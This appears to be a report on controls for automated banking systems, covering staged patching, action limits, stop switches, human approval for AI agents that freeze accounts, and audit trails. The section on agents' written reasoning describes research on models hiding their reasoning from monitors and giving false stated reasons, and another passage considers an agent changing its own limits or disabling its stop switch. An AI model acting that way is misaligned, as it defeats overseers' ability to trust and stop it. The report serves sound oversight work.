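CrowdStrike later promised to release such updates in stages and to give customers more control over when they received them. In a staged release, a small group of machines gets the update first, and the rest get it only if those machines keep working. If one in a hundred machines had received the faulty update first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

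A bank with 20,000 computers could do the same with an urgent patch. It might install the patch on 200 computers and wait 30 minutes, then on another 2,000 and wait an hour, before installing it on the rest. The waiting adds 90 minutes, which is acceptable if attackers need a day to exploit the flaw but not if they need ten minutes. The first 200 should include every important kind of machine, because a patch that works on office laptops can still break a payment server. If the bank has a spare payment server, it can patch that first.

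Staged release catches crashes that happen straight away. It may miss a fault that appears only when the bank closes its monthly accounts, so the bank also needs rollback, a way to return to the previous version. Even with rollback, a machine that can't start may need someone to repair it in person. Rollback also brings back the flaw the update was meant to fix, so the bank needs a temporary protection ready.

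Frequent patching makes this preparation more important. If each urgent patch has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, 20 patches a month will cause about one outage every four years. At 200 patches a month, the bank can expect more than two outages a year. The ESRB warns of the same effect but gives no figures.

UK regulators encourage "hot patching", in which software installs patches automatically without interrupting the service, Financial News reports. This avoids planned downtime, but a patch could still be faulty. In a paper that Crisanto and colleagues cite, the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, instead argues that people should accept more planned downtime as a sign of responsible security rather than a failure. If a payment system has to run at all hours, the bank would also need a spare system to take over during the repair.

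### Automatic defence and human approval

Supervisors are asking banks for faster automatic defences and for human approval of important actions. In May 2026, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury said that firms should consider automated defences that work at a speed comparable to that of AI-driven attacks. Baker McKenzie (2026) said it was unclear whether this applied to every financial firm or only to those using the most advanced AI. The law firm advises firms to record why they adopt such defences or decide against them.

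Crisanto and colleagues call for human approval of high-impact actions when banks use highly autonomous AI, and for reliable ways to stop an agent. Firms in the FCA's review also counted human approval for higher-risk actions among the controls that make AI useful. Buch supports AI defences if they come with validation and human oversight. In November 2026, UK regulators said that oversight must be "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes", according to Financial News.

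A bank can follow all of this advice for most containment. Disconnecting a laptop has a low impact, so software can do it under a plan that people have approved. An analyst who can quickly reconnect the laptop can still change the outcome. Tracing the intruder and deciding when to reconnect a server leave time for ordinary human approval.

The advice conflicts when an action is both urgent and high-impact. Suppose software detects a probable intruder on a payment server on payday. If it waits for approval, the intruder may start sending money, but if it isolates the server over a false alarm, thousands of people won't get their wages. The ESRB describes this as a choice between giving attackers more time and accepting an automatic response that could interrupt services. Neither the UK statement nor Buch's letter settles what a bank should do if approval would come too late.

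A bank can reduce the conflict by having the software take a less drastic step first. It could cut the connections that staff use to administer the server while letting payments continue, or hold only large payments to new recipients. Meanwhile, the software calls a named manager who has the authority to isolate the server and has practised the decision. If an answer normally comes within two minutes, then by the earlier arithmetic, waiting is better unless the software is at least 83% sure.

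The bank must still decide what happens if nobody answers. Attackers can strike when staff are likely to be away, as Bangladesh Bank's thieves did at the start of its weekend. With the figures used earlier, software should isolate the server if an intrusion is more than 45% likely, or more than 22% likely if the intruder is fast. Senior managers can approve this rule and its thresholds in advance. It is unsettled whether a supervisor would accept this as human approval of a high-impact action, so a bank would do well to ask before it needs to use the rule.

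An automatic shutdown also gives attackers another way to disrupt a bank. Someone who can't break into the payment system might still be able to fake an intrusion well enough to make the bank disconnect it. If several banks use the same security product, one false alarm could take their payment systems offline at once. A single faulty update caused similar simultaneous outages in 2024.

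## Limits, approvals and stop switches for automated systems

A bank that lets software freeze accounts or disconnect servers must be able to contain that software. Four controls can do this while the software runs: a limit on each action, a limit on total actions over a set period, human approval for actions that could cause more than a set level of harm, and a stop switch. Each prevents a different kind of damage, so one can't replace another.

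### Four controls on an agent that freezes accounts

An AI agent that looks for mule accounts might normally freeze about 60 a day. If a faulty update made it treat every salary from a large employer as stolen money, it could start freezing 100 accounts a minute.

| Control | Example for this agent | What it prevents | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each action | No freeze longer than 24 hours, and none on an account holding over €5,000 | A long freeze, or one on a large account | Any number of short freezes on small accounts |
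| Limit on total actions | At most 200 freezes in any 60 minutes | Thousands of wrongful freezes | The first 200, however harmful each one is |
| Human approval above a set level of harm | An analyst must agree before the agent freezes an employer's payroll account | A very harmful freeze, if the analyst spots the mistake | Everything below that level, and anything the analyst approves unread |
| Stop switch | A duty manager can take away the agent's power to freeze | Every freeze after the switch takes effect | Every freeze before then |

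If the bank limits only individual actions, the agent can freeze 4,500 accounts in 45 minutes without exceeding that limit. The limit on total actions stops the agent after two minutes, at 200 accounts.

With only a stop switch, the damage depends on how fast people are:

wrongful freezes = freezes per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes for the stop to take effect).

If these take ten minutes, four minutes and one minute, the agent freezes 1,500 accounts.

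If the limit is 200 freezes per clock hour, the agent can freeze 200 accounts between 10:58 and 11:00 and another 200 by 11:02. Applying the limit to any 60-minute period prevents this but still allows 4,800 freezes a day, so the bank also needs a daily limit.

*Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (Tan, 2026) reports that Menon, a former head of Singapore's central bank, has asked why an AI agent should have looser limits than an experienced portfolio manager. But even with the same limits on each action, an agent can have far more power than a person. An analyst who needs five minutes a case can freeze at most 84 accounts in a seven-hour day, while the faulty agent could freeze 42,000. The analyst's slowness limits the total, so a bank that automates her work has to replace that limit.

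A limit on total actions can also stop the agent when the bank needs it most. If thieves really are using 500 mule accounts, the agent will freeze 200 and leave 300 open. Thieves who know the limit could even sacrifice 200 cheap accounts to use it up. Reaching the limit should therefore alert an analyst, who can allow another 200 freezes after checking some of the first batch. If 10% of the first 200 were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have about an 89% chance of including at least one mistake, which she would still have to recognise. Checking the sample at a minute per freeze would take her 20 minutes, and mules can forward money in two to four minutes, so it would help to divide the sample among several analysts.

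### Knight Capital: millions of small orders

Automated trading firms faced this problem before banks' fraud departments did. In 2012, Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. In a 2013 order against the firm, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described what went wrong.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code in stages on the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the code that tracked how much of an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg afterwards. As a result, when Power Peg received an order, it kept trading after the order was complete.

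Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. In about 45 minutes after trading began at 9:30, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold another $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million.

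The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so an ordinary limit on order size would have let nearly all of them through. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the total positions in the account that received the trades, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. At that morning's average pace, an enforced limit would have taken effect in about a second. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

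Knight also had no written procedure for such an incident. Staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. A firm in this position should stop the system before diagnosing the fault.

### Citigroup: warnings that one trader could dismiss

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, described these events in their 2024 penalty decisions.

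A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the order, and the other $189 billion went to an algorithm that would sell it in portions through the day. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount.

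The regulators found that Citigroup had no control that would have rejected the whole basket, and that alerts about the mistaken trades took too long to reach the right people. They fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The algorithm sold less than 1% of what it received before the trader cancelled the order. Its slow pace gave the trader time to stop it, and the damage would have been far greater if it had tried to sell everything at once.

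Traders use the term "soft block" for a control that the user can dismiss and "hard block" for one that the user can't. If an agent that freezes accounts can exceed its limit by writing down a reason, the limit is only a soft block. It won't stop an agent that is confidently wrong, because that agent will always have a reason to give.

### What trading rules require

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, covers brokers that send orders directly to American markets. The EU's main rules on these controls are in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which applies to firms that trade by algorithm, and Britain kept a version of them after leaving the EU. Both Knight and Citigroup were therefore already required to have effective controls.

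| Control | US market access rule | EU algorithmic trading rules |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each order | Reject orders outside set limits on price or size | Limits on price, value and volume |
| Limit on the total | Block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a set credit or capital threshold | Limits on the number of messages and on how often a strategy can repeat, and a block on orders that threaten the firm's own risk thresholds |
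| Approval to exceed a limit | No set procedure | Only temporarily and in exceptional cases, after risk staff check the trade and a designated person authorises it |
| Stop switch | Not named in the rule | The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately |

The EU limit on repetition is the closest match to a limit on total freezes. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on. The EU procedure for exceeding a limit also addresses the weakness at Citigroup, where the person who made the mistake could dismiss the warnings about it.

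None of these rules applies to software that freezes bank accounts. A bank can copy the limits fairly directly, but stopping the software is harder. Customers can usually trade elsewhere when a trading firm stops sending orders, but payments keep arriving after a bank stops checking them, and the bank still has to handle them.

### Ceilings on what an agent may do

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose similar controls for AI agents that deal with customers, such as those that issue refunds or change credit limits. Each action *a* gets a value *v*(*a*) for how much it could matter, usually in money. The agent may act alone only if

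*v*(*a*) ≤ κ,

where κ is the ceiling for that agent. Above the ceiling, the action goes to a human approver, so the agent neither carries it out nor refuses it. A second ceiling, *K*, applies to the sum of *v*(*a*) over a recent period. If the agent breaches *K*, it loses its power to act alone until people have reviewed what happened.

Account freezes have no obvious price, so Aldridge and Krawciw suggest scoring such actions on a severity scale. A bank might give 1 point to freezing a spare savings account, 5 to an account that receives wages and 100 to an employer's payroll account. With κ at 5 and *K* at 300 points an hour, the payroll freeze exceeds κ, so the decision goes to an analyst. The faulty agent, freezing 100 wage accounts a minute, reaches *K* after 60 freezes, or 36 seconds. Scoring is better than counting freezes because it allows fewer of them when each does more harm.

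The scores should come from the bank's records, not the agent, since an agent that mistakes a payroll account for a mule's would also underestimate the harm of freezing it. Aldridge and Krawciw want people outside the team that develops the agent to set the ceilings, with lower ceilings for agents that act with less supervision. They also recommend adding up actions across agents built on the same model. If ten agents each have a limit of 200 freezes, one faulty model update could freeze 2,000 accounts.

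This design rests on reasoning, and nobody has yet shown that it works. The paper's simulations cover detecting changes in a model's behaviour and many firms making the same trades, but not ceilings.

### Singapore's framework for AI agents

The most developed official proposal is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper that MAS, Singapore's central bank, published with financial and technology companies on 3 July 2026. It places a check between an agent's decision to act and the action itself. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components, which would handle a proposed freeze as follows:

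1. The system checks the agent's identity against a register of approved agents.
2. It retrieves the rules that apply, which may come from the bank's policies, the law, the terms of a product or a customer's instructions.
3. It compares the freeze with those rules and reaches one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
4. It records the decision in a log that people can add to but can't secretly alter.

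People authorise most actions in advance, by registering the agent and writing the rules. Fintech News Singapore explains that "escalate" sends an action to a person before it happens, while "observe" lets it go ahead but flags it for monitoring. Escalating an action puts a human in the loop, whereas a human is at most on the loop when an action is only observed. The record includes what the agent proposed, its reasons and evidence, the rules that applied and the outcome.

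SAFR might not stop the faulty agent, because each wrongful freeze could pass when checked individually. The bank would have to add a rule that counts earlier freezes. To install the framework, the bank can either have the agent produce a record for checking before each action or use a gateway to intercept the commands the agent sends to other systems. A gateway seems safer for an agent that can freeze accounts, because it doesn't depend on the agent to submit its own actions, but it works only if the agent has no other route to the accounts.

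SAFR is not binding on banks in Singapore, although MAS's separate AI risk guidelines will still apply to their AI agents. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and that it does not indicate what future guidance will contain. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS made no commitment when asked whether SAFR could become mandatory.

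In November 2026, MAS managing director Chia Der Jiun said that agents with more discretion and more impact need stronger controls (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). MAS will develop a common "know your agent" protocol that would show a bank whom a customer's agent represents, what it may do and how reliable it is. This would help a bank decide which instructions to accept from outside agents, but the bank would still be responsible for the limits on its own freezing agent.

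### Who may press the switch

A stop switch is of little use unless someone authorized to use it is always available. The EU trading rules require compliance staff either to have direct access to the stop function or to be in contact at all times with someone who does. A bank could similarly let a duty manager on every shift stop the freezing agent without asking anyone.

It makes sense to let one person stop the agent but require two to restart it. Stopping it by mistake for ten minutes may let a few mules move money, but restarting it too early could freeze thousands more accounts. The manager also needs protection from blame for a reasonable false alarm, for the same reason as a reviewer who overrules a model.

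Thieves may try to use the stop switch to turn off a defence, so the bank should treat every stop as a possible attack until someone confirms who ordered it. The agent must not be able to change its limits, restore its own access or disable the switch. The switch should remove the agent's permissions in the account system, because a malfunctioning program may not respond to an instruction to stop.

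### Whether the signal arrives in time

Someone has to notice a problem before pressing the stop switch. EU rules require trading firms' monitoring systems to raise alerts within five seconds of the event. Even a five-second delay can be too long for an agent that takes many steps in a single run. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* argues that by the time a threshold triggers a review, the agent may already have made the decisions that matter. It contrasts such reviews with requiring approval before sensitive actions.

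Some faults produce no obvious signal. Aldridge and Krawciw simulated a fraud model that, after retraining, wrongly treated one group of customers as riskier. It declined 25% of that group's legitimate payments, up from 11%, and 5% of everyone else's, down from 11%. The overall decline rate stayed at 12.5% and fraud losses hardly changed, so alarms on those two figures never went off. A limit on total declines would also have missed the fault.

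A more sensitive statistic raised an alarm after 13 batches of 1,000 payments. But the bank can't calculate it until it knows which payments were fraudulent, which can take weeks. For that period, Aldridge and Krawciw propose a switch that sends payments to a person when the model's internal confidence drops. This might catch unfamiliar kinds of payment, but a model can be confident and wrong, as they acknowledge when they argue for separate ceilings. A bank can get a quicker, cruder signal by counting freezes by employer, region and account type. In the salary example, a limit on freezes among one employer's customers would stop the agent even sooner than a limit on all freezes.

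### What happens to unfinished actions

Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has done. The EU stop function cancels unfilled orders, but completed trades stand. Knight still had billions of dollars in unwanted positions when its system stopped. EU rules therefore also require a continuity plan with another way to manage outstanding orders and positions.

When the duty manager stops the freezing agent, some accounts will already be frozen, some of those customers won't know yet, and more freezes may be queued. The bank should cancel the queued freezes rather than pause them, because otherwise the agent could carry out the same mistaken freezes when it restarts. The bank also needs a list of every account the agent has acted on, so that staff can release the wrongly frozen ones together instead of waiting for each customer to call.

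The bank could make all of the agent's freezes expire after 24 hours unless a person confirms them. If staff are overwhelmed, this protects innocent customers but also releases money to any real money mules. Staff should therefore start with the accounts where wrongly keeping or lifting a freeze would do the most harm, such as those with wages due or a large recent payment from a stranger.

### Letting everything through or blocking everything

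If a bank stops the agent that freezes accounts, money mules can use their accounts freely, which engineers call failing open. If it stops software that must approve each payment, no customer can pay anyone, which they call failing closed. The bank has to choose between these outcomes before it installs the stop switch.

By the earlier arithmetic, refusing an unreviewed R$2,000 transfer costs less than releasing it only if the probability of fraud is above about 4.3%. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, releasing a transfer of that size costs R$0.20 on average. Releasing ordinary payments during an outage would therefore cost much less than refusing them, even if thieves noticed the outage and tried a hundred times as often. But about one in twelve of the payments flagged by the fraud model was fraudulent, or about 8%, so if the model still works and only the agent has stopped, the bank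 should keep holding flagged payments.

A bank's fallback for software outages should be stricter where one mistake could be enormous or illegal. Even if most payments are honest, the bank can't release €40 million unchecked, and it can't skip sanctions checks while its software is down. A sensible fallback might release small payments to people the customer has paid before, hold large payments to new recipients, and keep legally required checks in place.

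Aldridge and Krawciw recommend that when their fraud switch is triggered, the bank should hold the payment for a person to review, because automatically declining it harms honest customers and approving it defeats the switch's purpose. Holding payments works only while analysts can keep up, so the bank still needs a rule for those that nobody reviews in time.

### Whether staff can still do the work

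The longer the agent is off, the more the bank depends on staff to do the agent's work by hand. Suppose the agent investigates 2,000 accounts a day and a person needs 20 minutes for each. The bank would need about 95 analysts working seven hours a day to replace it. If the bank has kept only 15, they can investigate 315 accounts a day, and someone must choose which ones.

Analysts also need to be able to work without the agent. If it has been gathering the evidence and writing the case notes, they may not know where to find the records, or may no longer have permission to open them. Even with plenty of staff, an unfamiliar manual process can cause serious errors, as happened with Citigroup's $81 trillion credit.

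A bank can find out how well staff would cope without the agent by switching it off for a morning, with a way to restart it quickly. It should count how many cases staff finish, how many mistakes they make and how long they take to get started. EU trading firms must test their continuity arrangements every year, but a bank whose agent changes every month should probably test more often. Some tests should fall on busy days, because a quiet day will overstate how well staff would cope in an emergency. The duty manager needs to know the result, because she may hesitate to stop an agent that is freezing the wrong accounts if she expects 1,700 accounts a day to go unexamined.

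## Audit trails and checking decisions afterwards

After a duty manager stops an agent that has been freezing the wrong accounts, staff have to find every account it froze and work out what went wrong. They can do this only if the bank kept an audit trail, a record that lets others reconstruct what the bank decided, on what information and by whose authority.

A technical log isn't enough to check a decision afterwards. A line such as "payment service, 14:03:07, request refused, 8 milliseconds" helps an engineer find a fault, but it doesn't record why the bank refused the payment or who had allowed software to refuse it. An explanation gives reasons for a score, but those reasons may be wrong. An audit requires someone to examine the records and compare them with other evidence, and a bank can keep an excellent audit trail for years without anyone doing this.

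In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) use their own term, "decision–action lineage", for a record that runs from the source data through the decision to the action and its effects. They want this record to include an entry for every handoff between AI agents. If one agent gathers the evidence and another freezes the account, investigators need that entry to tell which one made a mistake.

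### One blocked payment

Suppose the customer sends €2,000 to a new payee and this time the software blocks it. A useful record might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 November, received 14:03:07.212, blocked 14:03:07.220 |
| Inputs as they stood | Payee's account nine days old; 12 payments received in the past 24 hours; no fraud markers; customer's usual phone |
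| Model and rules | Fraud model 7.3, code revision 4417; payment rules, version 112 |
| Score and threshold | 0.93; block at 0.90 or above |
| Action | Blocked |
| Authorising policy | Automatic blocks up to €5,000, approved by the head of fraud on 1 September, expires 28 February |
| Human involvement | None before the block; an analyst rang the customer at 15:10 |
| Later outcome | False block: the payee was a builder with a new business account, and the customer sent the money again at 15:26 |

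The bank should add the analyst's call and the outcome as new entries, so that nobody has to edit the original.

Staff should also record "no fraud reported" and "legitimate" as separate outcomes, or later reviewers will count undetected crimes as correct approvals. In Abolfadl's simulation of euro instant payments, investigators confirmed only 14.5% of the criminal payments. They saw only the cases that an older set of rules had flagged, and the system recorded everything else as legitimate.

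### Why a link to the data isn't enough

Suppose the bank saves space by storing a link to the payee's account instead of the inputs themselves, and an auditor follows that link three months later. The builder's account is now about 100 days old and has an ordinary history, so the model gives a score of 0.15 when she runs it again. She may conclude that the software malfunctioned in November, although it did exactly what the head of fraud had approved. Conversely, if the bank released a payment and other victims have since reported the payee, the new fraud markers will make the release look careless.

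A bank can avoid this by copying the input values into the record, or by keeping its full payment history and recalculating them. Recalculation works only if the code ignores everything that happened later. Abolfadl's design defines each of its 29 inputs by a period that ends just before the payment. For a payment at time *t* and a period of length *W*, an earlier event at time *h* counts only if

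*t* − *W* ≤ *h* < *t*.

To test this, Abolfadl replaced all the later events with different ones and checked that no earlier value changed. A separate test compared the code for live payments with the code for past data. The tests exposed three errors that had passed code review. The first gave every account a false payment before its first real one. The second mixed up the money an account had sent with the money it had received, and the third counted payments from the same millisecond as if they had come earlier. The last two were in the code for live payments, so an auditor who recalculated the inputs with the code for past data would have got values that the live model never used.

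The system's log stores the model version, the code revision, a fingerprint of the set of inputs, the time each stage took and the explanation given. Abolfadl doesn't list the input values among the stored items. An auditor can use the fingerprint to confirm that she has the right set, but she can't recover the values from it, so exact reconstruction depends on the bank keeping its payment history intact. Storing the values too would take little space. At eight bytes each, 29 values per payment for 10 million payments a day take up about 2.3 gigabytes, or less than a terabyte a year before backups.

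Even the model's version number may not identify what ran. Abolfadl converted a fraud model to a common file format that rounds its arithmetic more coarsely. The average score changed by less than one ten-millionth, but many scores lay very close to the alert threshold, so 774 of 303,129 decisions changed and alerts rose by 12%, from 6,458 to 7,232. The record should therefore identify the exact file the bank was running.

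All of these tests used simulated payments, and the same person designed the simulated crimes and the system meant to detect them. The most accurate model, which keeps a memory of each account's past dealings, ranked payments far better than a conventional one, scoring 0.172 against 0.005 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With 200 alerts a day, however, each model found 40 of the 44 confirmed crimes in the test period. Abolfadl measured only the conventional model's speed, so the 7.97 milliseconds reported earlier may not apply to the more accurate one. The tests are good evidence that recalculated inputs and converted models can go wrong unnoticed, but weaker evidence of how the system would perform in a bank.

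### How a chain of hashes exposes tampering

Someone who wants to hide a mistake or a theft may try to change the records. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. With a good hash function, changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same one. Abolfadl's log links its entries in a chain:

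1. The program calculates a fingerprint of the first entry.
2. It adds that fingerprint to the second entry and calculates a fingerprint of the two together.
3. It adds the result to the third entry, and so on, so that each fingerprint depends on every entry before it.
4. To check the log, an auditor recalculates the fingerprints from the beginning. The first mismatch shows where the trouble starts, and she can still rely on the entries before it.

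The effect appears in a toy version where each fingerprint is the remainder after dividing (7 × the previous fingerprint + the amount in euros) by 97, starting from zero.

| Entry | Amount | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes the first amount to €200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2,000 | 60 | 6 |
| 2 | €350 | 91 | 4 |
| 3 | €90 | 48 | 21 |

The second and third amounts are the same in both versions, but their fingerprints differ. (A real hash function has vastly more than 97 possible results, so a forger can't find a match by trial and error.)

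A forger who controls the whole log could still recalculate every later fingerprint and produce a chain with no mismatches. The bank can guard against this by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to someone outside the forger's control, such as its external auditor. If the auditor holds 48 and the log now ends in 21, someone has changed it. If she receives a fingerprint every hour, she can't rule out changes made in the hour before each one arrived.

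A matching chain proves that nobody has altered the entries since the auditor received their fingerprint, but not that the entries were complete or correct when the system made them. The thieves at Bangladesh Bank sent orders with a real employee's credentials, and a hash chain would have preserved those orders under the employee's name. Abolfadl's system writes its log separately from the decision so that a slow disk can't delay a payment. If the system crashes before it writes the entry, the bank could carry out a decision and never record it. To find such gaps, the bank can compare the number of entries each day with the number of payments its separate settlement system handled.

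### Fast explanations and false ones

An explanation in the record is useful as evidence only if it reflects how the model reached its score. The thorough explanation method in Abolfadl's design repeatedly alters the information around a payment and measures how the score changes. This took a median of 576 milliseconds, nearly three times the design's 200-millisecond limit for the whole decision. Abolfadl therefore ran this method in advance and trained a second model to imitate its results. The second model took a median of 2.4 milliseconds.

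It's still unclear whether the fast explanations, which were produced 241 times faster, match the slow ones. In 57 test cases, the two methods' lists of the five most important related payments overlapped by 90%. But the median case had only one related payment to list, so the lists would have agreed even if the second model had learned nothing. Abolfadl reported this as a null result.

The same system drafts passages for money-laundering reports. When an alert came from a general indicator rather than specific payments, the draft read "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)". This implied evidence that didn't exist, in a document meant for the authorities. The zero made the mistake easy to spot, and Abolfadl changed the program to state when an indicator doesn't identify any transaction.

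Some explanations are easier to check than others. A chart that attributes 0.35 of a score to "new payee" gives an auditor nothing to compare with the customer's account. If the explanation is that the score would fall below the threshold without two particular payments, she can remove those payments and run the model again. Abolfadl prefers the second kind for investigators. Even when accurate, it shows only what affected the score, and the customer may have had an innocent reason for both payments.

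### An AI agent's written reasoning

Many AI agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A bank can store this text next to the action, but it proves only that the agent wrote those words. The agent may have reached its decision in some other way, even though the text will often look like the explanation an auditor wants.

This evidence is likely to become less reliable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) reports OpenAI's research on two abilities that could make written reasoning less useful to a monitor. One is solving problems without writing the steps down, which improves as models get better at predicting text. The other is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which can increase with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on text from other models. Both are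 imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but the researchers conclude that together they indicate more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from testing new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Neither organisation studied banks' agents, which may run on older or simpler models. Banks that upgrade to newer models should expect the problem to grow.

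An auditor should give more weight to what an agent did than to its written reasoning. The agent's actions include the data it retrieved, the commands it sent and the permissions it used. Suppose an agent writes that it froze an account because the payee's history resembled a money mule's. If other systems' logs show that it never opened that history, the stated reason is false. The written reasoning can still help the auditor decide where to look first.

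### What EU law requires banks to keep

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks since 17 January 2025. Article 12 of its technical standards, published in June 2024, requires banks to log events involving access, system changes, computer operations and network traffic. Banks must protect the logs against tampering and deletion, and be able to detect when logging fails. They must also synchronise the clocks on all their systems with a reliable source. If the payment system's clock ran two seconds fast, investigators might think that a fraud marker arrived before the bank released a payment when it arrived afterwards.

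Under Article 12, each bank sets its own retention period, taking into account its business and security aims, its reasons for recording the event and its assessment of technology risks. The standards as first published required banks to keep evidence about security incidents for no longer than necessary for its purpose. A correction published by the Council of the EU changes that provision but still sets an upper limit.

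These rules are aimed at intrusions and misuse of data. Article 12 doesn't list scores, thresholds or the policy that authorised a decision, so a bank could log every sign-in and software change as required and still be unable to show why it blocked a particular payment.

The AI Act comes closer to covering individual decisions, but mostly for systems not used in bank security. It requires high-risk AI systems to generate logs automatically. Under Article 19, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, providers must keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Providers that are financial institutions must keep them with the documents they hold under financial services law.

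The European Union's 2026 amending law postponed these logging duties for credit models to December 2027. Under the law, they apply to a model already on the market or in use by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank could run an older credit model for years without them.

Most fraud and money-laundering models fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, and draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would keep them outside, according to William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*. Where the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does apply, it may be too short. Starling's sanctions screening was faulty for more than five years before anyone noticed, and staff needed old records to find out what it had missed.

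### What checking afterwards can replace

The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) describes oversight as including testing before release, monitoring during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Investigation can do several of the jobs that a second person used to do before a payment left. If the bank finds that it wrongly blocked the builder's payment, it can apologise, release the money and change the threshold for new business accounts. If it finds that a manager raised an agent's limits without approval, it can discipline the manager, and others will be less tempted to do the same. If a customer disputes a decision, the bank can show what information its software had at the time.

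Checking afterwards can't prevent the first irreversible loss. If software wrongly freezes an account, a review the next morning can shorten the harm, but if it wrongly releases an instant payment, the money has usually gone by then. A complete record of a mistaken €40 million payment would help the bank trace the money or sue for it, but other controls have to stop the payment from leaving. Later review is therefore a reasonable substitute for prior approval when each mistake is small or reversible, provided the review happens before the software can repeat the mistake many times.

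### How soon a repeated error comes to light

Suppose software blocks 10,000 payments a day and a faulty rule is responsible for one block in 100. An auditor picks records at random, as in the randomised audits described earlier, and recognises the fault whenever she sees it. The chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one faulty block is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

If the fault starts just after a review, the results are:

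| Review | Records checked each time | Average time until she finds the fault | Wrong blocks by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 100 | 1.6 days | 160 |
| Monthly | 100 | 47 days | 4,700 |
| Monthly | 3,000 | 30 days | 3,000 |

Checking 3,000 records once a month takes as much work as checking 100 a day. The monthly check is almost certain to expose the fault the first time, but it harms about 19 times as many customers before the check finds it. At five minutes a record, checking 100 records would take a little over eight hours a day, about one full-time auditor's work. If she recognised the fault only half the time, she would need about two and a half days on average to find it.

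Daily review is still too slow for some failures. The faulty freezing agent described earlier could freeze 144,000 accounts in a day if nothing else stopped it. A bank also needs trend alarms, which alert staff when a count or rate moves outside its usual range.

An alarm on the total number of blocks would take days to reveal the faulty rule. If blocks occurred independently at an average of 10,000 a day, the daily total would typically vary by about 100 through chance alone, so 100 extra blocks a day wouldn't stand out at first. After nine days there would be 900 extra blocks against a typical chance variation of 300, which is hard to attribute to chance. Real payments also vary with paydays and holidays, so detection would probably take longer. As with the freezing agent, counts for smaller groups can give a quicker signal. If all the extra blocks affected one employer's customers, who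 normally have four blocks a day between them, an alarm on that group could go off within hours.

Alarms should also go off when a number is too low. At Starling, a simple alarm for a week without sanctions alerts would have given staff a reason to investigate months sooner.

An auditor from outside the team that runs the software should choose which records to examine, since the team might pick only records without problems. The auditor can start by comparing the log's latest fingerprint with a separately held copy, then draw entries at random and run their stored inputs through the stored model. If the scores match, the software worked as configured, but the configuration may be wrong. Testing the configuration requires cases whose correct answers the auditor already knows. At Starling, an auditor could have entered people from the sanctions list as test customers. Because the software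 was using only 39 of the 3,088 names, about 99% of those tests would probably have raised no alert.

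## Responsibility for wrong decisions and the customer's right to contest them

An auditor who checks random samples may need days to find a faulty rule, but a customer whose account the rule has frozen will usually notice the next time she tries to pay for something. Her complaint could be the bank's fastest warning if someone at the bank hears it and can act on it.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

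During the pandemic, Bank of America paid out unemployment benefits for 12 American states on prepaid debit cards. In the summer of 2020, a surge of cardholders reported transactions they hadn't made. Two regulators, the OCC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), later penalised the bank for how it handled these reports. The bank accepted the CFPB's order without admitting or denying its findings.

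According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), staff investigated each report until late September 2020. They might compare the place of the transaction with where the customer lived or usually shopped, look at footage from the cash machine's camera, or contact the customer. On 28 September the bank introduced an automated filter with three indicators. If a report matched any one of them, the software classified the transaction as genuine, and the bank froze the account of the customer who had made the report. The customer could then not spend the benefits on the card or receive new ones.

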